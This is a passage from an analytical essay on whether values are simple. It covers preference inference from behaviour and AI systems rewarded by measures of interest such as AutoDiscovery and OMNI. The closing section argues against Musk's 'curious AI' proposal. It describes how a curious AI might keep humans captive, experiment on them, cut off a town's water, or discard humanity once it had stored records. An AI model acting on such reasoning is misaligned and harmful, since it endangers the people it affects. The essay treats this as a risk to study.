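Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, and monists often claim simplicity as an advantage of their moral theories. Ross thought it was more important for a moral theory to fit the facts than to be simple, and by facts he meant the convictions thoughtful people hold after reflection.

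Carlsmith describes the usual practice in ethics as curve-fitting. Philosophers treat their intuitions as imperfect evidence of underlying principles and look for principles that fit, and some give up more accuracy than others for the sake of elegance. Carlsmith asks why anyone should think intuitions are evidence of such principles.

Description length gives one way to weigh a principle's simplicity against its accuracy. Suppose a short principle takes 200 bits to state and gets 90 out of 100 moral judgements right, while a longer one takes 300 bits and gets them all right. Recording which ten judgements are exceptions takes about 44 bits, so the short principle has the lower total, 244 bits against 300. With 1,000 judgements and 100 exceptions, recording the exceptions takes about 464 bits, which brings the short principle's total to 664 bits and makes the longer principle the better choice.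 A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't always favour the simpler principle, because the result depends on how many judgements we have and how many we are prepared to dismiss.

Dismissing data that don't fit a simple theory is easier to defend in science than in ethics. If a few readings of a planet's position fall off the predicted curve, an astronomer can blame the telescope, because the planet had a definite position and the telescope may have shaken. A moral intuition that doesn't fit a theory is an error only if there is something for it to be wrong about. A commenter in Dai's thread remarked that the usual arguments for preferring simple theories apply to facts and not to values.

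A moral realist, who believes that moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, would disagree. A commenter on Dai's earlier essay, apparently the philosopher Toby Ord (others in the discussion call him Toby), observed that realism fits well with simple values and anti-realism with complex ones. If values depend on human nature, they can inherit its complexity without violating Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. He thought people on the site were far too confident of anti-realism, and cited a survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward realism and 27.7 per cent toward anti-realism. Someone replied that the gap was much smaller among specialists in the field, at 42.5 to 38.2 per cent.

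The survey supports Ord's complaint about overconfidence, but it is weak evidence that values are simple. Ross was a realist who compared moral principles to the axioms of mathematics, and he still thought there were several. A realist also needs some reason to expect moral facts to be simple. In physics the reason is a long record of simple laws making correct predictions, and ethics has no such record.

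### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that we can't work out what people value by observing what they do and choosing the simplest explanation.

They describe a person by two components. The reward function R gives a score to every action in every situation, according to how much the person values it. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. If π is the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, then

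p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π, and every reward function R is consistent with it, because for each R some planner p produces exactly that behaviour. An assistant that acts on a guess about R could therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, there is some reward function consistent with π under which its result falls short of the best by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

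The natural remedy is to choose the pair with the shortest description. For example, suppose a woman eats vegetables all week and a whole cake on Friday nights, then regrets the cake. The table gives five explanations of her behavior, with made-up description lengths that assume it takes 1,000 bits to record what she does.

| What she values | How she chooses | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Health, and cake up to a point | Sensibly, but badly when tired | 1,300 |
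| Exactly what she does | Perfectly | 1,010 |
| Nothing | By fixed habits | 1,010 |
| The opposite of everything she does | By always picking the worst option | 1,020 |
| Ill health, and avoiding a little cake | By the reverse of the planner in the first row | 1,310 |

Most of us would accept the first row. The next three are absurd, but Mindermann and Armstrong prove that they are close to the shortest possible pairs. Any pair of p and R, plus a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, determines her behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the record of what she does. The three absurd pairs consist of that record and a few extra bits.

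The last row is the most troubling. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both components takes only a short instruction and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If we turn description lengths into probabilities, a difference of only ten bits makes the shorter explanation about a thousand times as likely. But which of the two pairs is shorter depends on the programming language, so those odds would reflect the observer's choice of language rather than anything about the woman.

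The proofs assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a planner take little code, though somebody could design one that encodes the first row as a single 0. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the first row is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account has to separate preference from bias in great detail. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and one person may change her mind when someone argues with her. A sensible account would contain a choice on each of these points as well as a description of the behaviour.

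The result doesn't depend on the conjecture or on human values being complex. If the woman wanted only one simple thing, the correct pair might be among the shortest, but its reverse and the three absurd pairs would still be about as short. Asking her what she wants doesn't help, because her answers are part of her behaviour and every row accounts for them.

This is a problem for both sides of Dai's dispute. He distinguished what people do from what they would value on reflection, and no amount of observing people's behavior can show where the two differ, even when combined with a preference for simpler explanations.

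People can judge one another's motives, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. One such assumption might be that regret after a good night's sleep is usually a sign of a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a small set of these assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data. If so, there could be a short rule for finding out what people value, even if a description of the values themselves would be very long. The rule would work only with people to observe. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky similarly recommends learning human values in detail before trying to tidy them up.

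## Measures of interest as targets for AI systems

Engineers already have to decide how a machine should choose what to investigate next, which is a narrower version of the choice between a short formula for value and values learned from people. Some reward the machine according to a formula for interest. Others use a model trained on human text or ratings to predict what people would find interesting. Both kinds of system exist, so people can judge what each one finds.

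### Rewarding a machine for changing its mind

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name. The user supplies a dataset but no research question. Language models propose an experiment on the data, predict its outcome, write and run the code, and review the result. From data on freshwater fish, for example, the system produced the hypothesis that neighbouring South American river basins have more similar rates of evolution than distant ones. Because it can test 500 such hypotheses on each dataset, it uses a formula to decide which lines of inquiry to continue.

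The reward is Bayesian surprise, a form of information gain. Agarwal and colleagues measure a language model's belief by asking it 30 times whether a hypothesis is true, before and after it sees the results. If k of the n earlier answers and m of the n later ones are yes, then

belief before = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

belief after = (1 + k + m) / (2 + 2n)

A finding counts as surprising if the model's belief crosses 0.5. Suppose the model answers yes 24 times out of 30 beforehand, which gives a belief of 0.78. If it answers yes 3 times out of 30 afterwards, the belief falls to 0.45 and the finding counts. If it answers yes 9 times, the belief falls to 0.55 and the finding doesn't count, even though most of the later answers were no.

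The formula includes the earlier answers because language models tend to disregard their prior beliefs when given new evidence. In one test, a model assigned a belief of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. After being given 25 facts in favour and 25 against, it assigned 0.51, about what the evidence alone would suggest. Combining the answers from before and after gives 0.74. The weight of the evidence is a matter of choice, and a version from February 2026 lets the researcher set it. That version also rewards the size of the change in belief, rather than only whether the belief crosses one half.

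AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis builds on earlier results. It mostly returns to branches that have produced surprises, but sometimes tries neglected ones. With the same reward and budget, it found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods, and did best on 17 of 21 datasets.

### What people thought of the findings

So far this shows only that the system is good at surprising a language model. Agarwal and colleagues also ran the search with three other rewards, based on asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. They then had more than 500 of the resulting hypotheses rated by three people each. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

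| What the search rewarded | Surprise to people | Interest to people | Usefulness to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's change of belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The model's answer on surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The model's answer on interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The model's answer on usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

(The paper also divides the surprise ratings by how familiar the raters were with the subject. For the first row, the three groups score 0.64, 0.66 and 0.62, and it is unclear how the overall figure can be higher than all of them.)

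The formula predicts human surprise far better than the model's own report does. This supports the descriptive claim, although the raters were not quite the "domain experts" the paper calls them. They had a master's degree or doctorate in a broad technical field, but some knew little about the dataset, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

However, the formula did not produce more interesting or more useful hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Another explanation is that survey respondents were asked whether the hypothesis was interesting, and a question can be interesting whatever its answer is. A third is that all the versions chose from much the same candidates. The language model is instructed to propose a "creative and interesting new experiment", so a learned model of interest influenced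 the list before the formula scored anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the formula would find without that influence.

### Why surprising findings are often wrong

AutoDiscovery can't exploit the encrypting device described earlier, because its instructions forbid it from creating data. But a reward for surprise also favours mistakes.

Suppose a statistical test detects a real relationship 80 per cent of the time and reports one 5 per cent of the time when none exists. If half of the tested hypotheses are true, about 6 per cent of the positive results will be wrong. If only one in twenty is true, about 54 per cent will be wrong. A model with accurate beliefs gives positive results for such unlikely hypotheses a low probability, so a search that rewards surprise will favour them.

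In most of AutoDiscovery's surprises, the model had predicted a relationship that the analysis did not support. Such a result may be a discovery, but a small or noisy dataset could also produce it. Two annotators examined 175 of the experiments and judged about 98 per cent of them valid and faithfully coded. This is reassuring about the procedure, but a valid experiment can still give a wrong result. Agarwal and colleagues warn that without human oversight the system may generate spurious findings, partly because language models sometimes refer to variables that the dataset doesn't contain.

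### A searcher that never gets bored

The original system also compared each result with the model's beliefs from before the search began. If it found that people with more education save less, contrary to those beliefs, it could then test the same relationship among men, among women and among people over forty, and receive a reward each time. Schmidhuber's observer would have lost interest after the first result or two.

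In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking what it believed. They used five datasets and tested 200 hypotheses in each run. Under the old method, an average of 85 findings per run counted as surprising. Showing the model earlier findings removed more than half of these surprises but created some new ones, so the total fell by about 37 per cent.

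Specialists in neuroscience and social science partly confirmed the problem. They judged that earlier findings would have been informative about 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience (30 per cent) and 8 of 32 in social science (25 per cent), so these 21 may not have been real surprises. The model's rates were somewhat higher, which may mean that it overestimates how often one finding implies another.

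The obvious repair is to reward only findings that remain surprising in light of earlier ones. When the researchers made only this change, the system explored different hypotheses but found almost exactly as many such surprises as before. The better measure of interest did not by itself improve the search, because the system still picked at random from the untested hypotheses on whichever branch it had chosen.

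Changing how the system picks hypotheses produced an improvement of about 31 per cent. It now rejects a hypothesis if earlier findings alone would shift the model's belief by more than 0.2, and from the rest it picks the one least similar to what it has already tested. It measures similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Novelty search used a hand-picked distance between behaviours. Here the distance comes from a model trained on text, so the system again depends on judgements about which differences matter, and these are harder to inspect.

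Information gain is more straightforward to use once people have decided what they want to know. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and Choi, 2026) uses it to choose experiments on an unknown system. A language model proposes families of equations, a numerical program fits them to the data and calculates how well the evidence supports each, and the next experiment is the one with the largest expected information gain. On four benchmarks, the method predicted the systems more accurately than other approaches based on language models, and it recovered the exact form of the equations more often. The user asked for accurate equations and can check their accuracy, so the method's success doesn't depend on information gain being the right measure of interest.

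### Asking a language model what is interesting

When nobody has set the question, a researcher can have a language model judge what is worth pursuing. Lehman and Stanley, who developed novelty search, wrote *OMNI* (2023) with two others, and it introduced this approach. *OMNI* deals with agents that learn one skill after another in an environment with far more tasks than they could attempt. Learning progress can identify tasks that an agent is able to learn, but many of those are trivial variations. For example, a robot might make steady progress at putting a red block on a blue one, then a blue block on a green one, and so on for every pair of colours.

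*OMNI* argues that a system can ask a large language model which tasks are worth learning, rather than rely on a definition of an interesting task, because such models have absorbed human notions of interest from what people have written.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to a system that invents its own tasks and writes the code for the environments in which an agent attempts them. The system keeps an archive of tasks and adds new ones to it.

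1. The system selects a small batch of related tasks from the archive.
2. A language model reads them and proposes a new task that ought to be interesting, and the system produces the code for it.
3. The system finds a fixed number of tasks in the archive that are most similar to the new one.
4. A language model compares the new task with these and judges whether it is interesting, for example because it is novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile.
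5. A task that passes can serve as a stepping stone to later ones.

The procedure imitates how researchers get an idea from a few papers and then search the literature to see whether it is new. It needs the second judgement because the whole archive would be too long for the model to read at once, and because models are often better at recognising a good proposal than at writing one.

Suppose the archive contains a task in which a robot crosses a narrow bridge. A language model would probably reject a version with a bridge one metre longer and accept one with a bridge that sways. Most people would agree, though both versions are new and neither needs much more code than the original. Rules based on pixels or description length got this kind of judgement wrong in the video game example.

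The criterion isn't simple in the sense used here because, although the question put to the model is short, the answer depends on billions of numbers learned from human writing. It also isn't formal, because the model can take account of what a task is about. *OMNI* and its successor in effect give up the search for a formula, and their alternative works only as well as the model captures what people find interesting.

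### Interesting to a person or to the machine

In their position paper, Schmidhuber and Herrmann accept that in practice such systems can find their way through a nearly infinite range of tasks while avoiding dull or repetitive ones. But they object that people and machines may not learn from the same things. For example, a language model learns nothing from a multiplication table that teaches a seven-year-old a lot. The model might learn a great deal from a year of readings from a chemical plant, which few people would want to read.

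Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that language models have no special insight into what they are about to understand. When a model rates a task as promising, it applies a standard it learned from people, which may be of little use in fields nobody has explored. They accept that humans and machines may eventually find the same things interesting, but see no reason to assume that current models are close to that point.

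This is a strong objection if the aim is to improve the machine, but a weaker one if the aim is to find things that people will value, because a task that teaches the machine a lot but interests nobody would then be a failure. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also have no ready substitute. A machine could try to learn which material will improve it, but they point out that the answer changes as it learns, that each example may require an entire round of training, and that it is very hard to tell which of the many items in a round caused an improvement.

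AutoDiscovery avoids choosing between the two standards by rewarding what surprises the model and assuming that the limits of the model's knowledge will approach those of human knowledge. While those limits roughly coincide, a finding that surprises the model will often surprise people too. This will stop working if models come to know much more than people do, because many facts that would surprise a biologist will no longer surprise the model.

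### Rating mathematical problems

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models have absorbed human notions of interest. The study asked 63 people with some university mathematics to rate problems for interest and difficulty from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Of the 18 problems, eight came from American school competitions, eight were variants the researchers wrote by changing the numbers or the steps, and two were controls, including "What is 28 + 13?" Twelve language models rated the same problems, most of them 20 times each.

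Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people at random into two halves, one half's average ratings accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's. The best models predicted the average about as well as a group of other people would. These figures are imprecise because there were only 18 problems, and the easy addition problem probably raises them, since any sensible rater will give it a low score.

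The models did much worse on other measures. People distinguished interest from difficulty. On average, their ratings of one accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in their ratings of the other. For the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the figure was 90 per cent or more. These models may have rated difficulty instead of interest. Doing so would work quite well on competition problems, where the two often go together, but badly on a hard and tedious calculation.

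The models also failed to reproduce how much people disagree. Suppose half of the raters give a problem 20 and the other half give it 80, while a model gives it 50 every time. The averages match, but each human rating is 30 points from the model's. Mishra and colleagues measured this gap as the average distance the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human sample and ranged from 12.4 to 21.9 for the models. Mistral 7B, a small model, had the best score, while GPT-5 and o3 were among the worst.

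Pooling the ratings of several models brought their spread closer to that of human ratings. Combining three Mistral models with o3 gave one of the closest matches, and pools chosen on some of the problems came within about 9 points on the others. But adding more models tended to make the match worse, and even models whose ratings spread widely may vary for different reasons than people do. The models' reasons for finding problems interesting correlated only weakly with those that people chose.

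In a further test, 30 people rated 90 problems that three models had written. Some of the problems contradicted themselves or had no correct answer, so the researchers first removed those by hand. The raters found the remaining problems engaging. A system that generated its own mathematics would also have to filter out flawed problems, or have people do it.

### Many models, one river

A learned model of interest that captures only average taste could make a culture duller. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found signs of this in how language models answer questions with many good answers. They collected about 26,000 such questions from real conversations with chatbots and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each.

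The researchers then compared the embeddings of the answers, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79 per cent of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

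Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is only about 0.1. But two answers to the same question share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. An answer comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief can easily score 0.7. The convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all the pairs in one of the original tests.

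They also show that the river is not an artefact of the measure, since a language model that read the answers without using embeddings found a river in 80 per cent of 750 new metaphors from 15 models, and in 90 per cent of 2,150 from the original study. However, neither team knows how often people would choose a river. The image goes back at least to Heraclitus, and the models could be reflecting what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting a small sample of answers from paid participants, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Anyone who wants to train a model of interest on new human judgements will face the same difficulty.

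Changing the instructions can make models' answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas rose only slightly, from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, which could be due to chance. More answers were also impossible to classify, and nobody assessed their quality.

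Uniform answers matter less if a later step can identify unusual answers that are valuable. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score answers. Jiang and colleagues compared scores from six reward models, 56 language models and four models prompted to act as judges with 31,250 human annotations, using 25 raters for each answer or pair of answers. The scores matched people's average ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good or when raters disagreed.

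Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If all the answers in a group have nearly the same average rating, chance differences between raters account for much of the remaining variation, and even a perfect model would correlate less well. Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine this part of the work. Whatever its cause, a poor fit among equally good answers matters once a system maximises the score. Suppose people like the river and the thief equally, and a reward model gives them 0.81 and 0.80. Those scores describe people's taste almost perfectly, but a writing system trained hard enough to maximise the score would write only about rivers.

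### Whether a curious machine would spare humanity

The systems described so far use interest to choose experiments, tasks or sentences. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has proposed that interest would also protect humanity, because a maximally curious AI would find humans interesting and spare them. Scott Alexander replied that an AI could find humans interesting and still keep them captive or experiment on them.

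The way people treat other species supports Alexander's point. Because biologists find fruit flies fascinating, they have bred them in bottles for over a century, irradiated them and removed their genes one at a time. The flies have not died out, but they are not safe. Similarly, the knowledge-seeking agent that cut off a town's water supply would do so because it found the town interesting.

For Musk's argument to work, humanity must also be more interesting than anything else the machine could do with the same land and energy. Whether this is true depends on how the machine measures interest. If it measures compression progress, then at the rates given earlier, 800,000 encrypting devices could match everything that eight billion people take in through their senses, even if all of it were new and fully compressible.

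A machine whose goal was knowledge about people in particular would have a reason to keep some of them, but perhaps not many. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate almost any proportion in the population to within about one percentage point. Studying the other billions would mostly add details about individuals, which might or might not count as interesting by the machine's measure.

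A learned model of interest would do better than a simple formal criterion in one respect, because it would have learned that people find other people interesting. But much of what people write and read is about wars, murders and disasters, so a machine that arranged the world to score highly on such a model might produce a besieged city rather than a peaceful village.

A defender of Musk's proposal could say that people are most interesting when they are free. Someone who wants to understand how wolves live will watch them in a forest, since caged wolves behave differently. Human culture also keeps producing things that no experimenter would have thought of. This is a good reason for a curious machine to leave at least some people alone, but it gives the machine no reason to help them in a famine. It also doesn't protect everyone, because a careful scientist would want an undisturbed group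 and several groups to experiment on.

The defender could also point out that extinction is irreversible. A machine that doesn't yet know what it might learn from humanity would be foolish to destroy the only source. This argument weakens as the machine learns more, or once it can store enough genomes, brain scans and records to recreate humanity at any time.

Musk's supporters might answer that nobody intends curiosity to be the only goal, and that a curious machine could also care about people. Such a machine would be much safer, but its safety would come from its concern for people, which its designers would still have to specify or have the machine learn.
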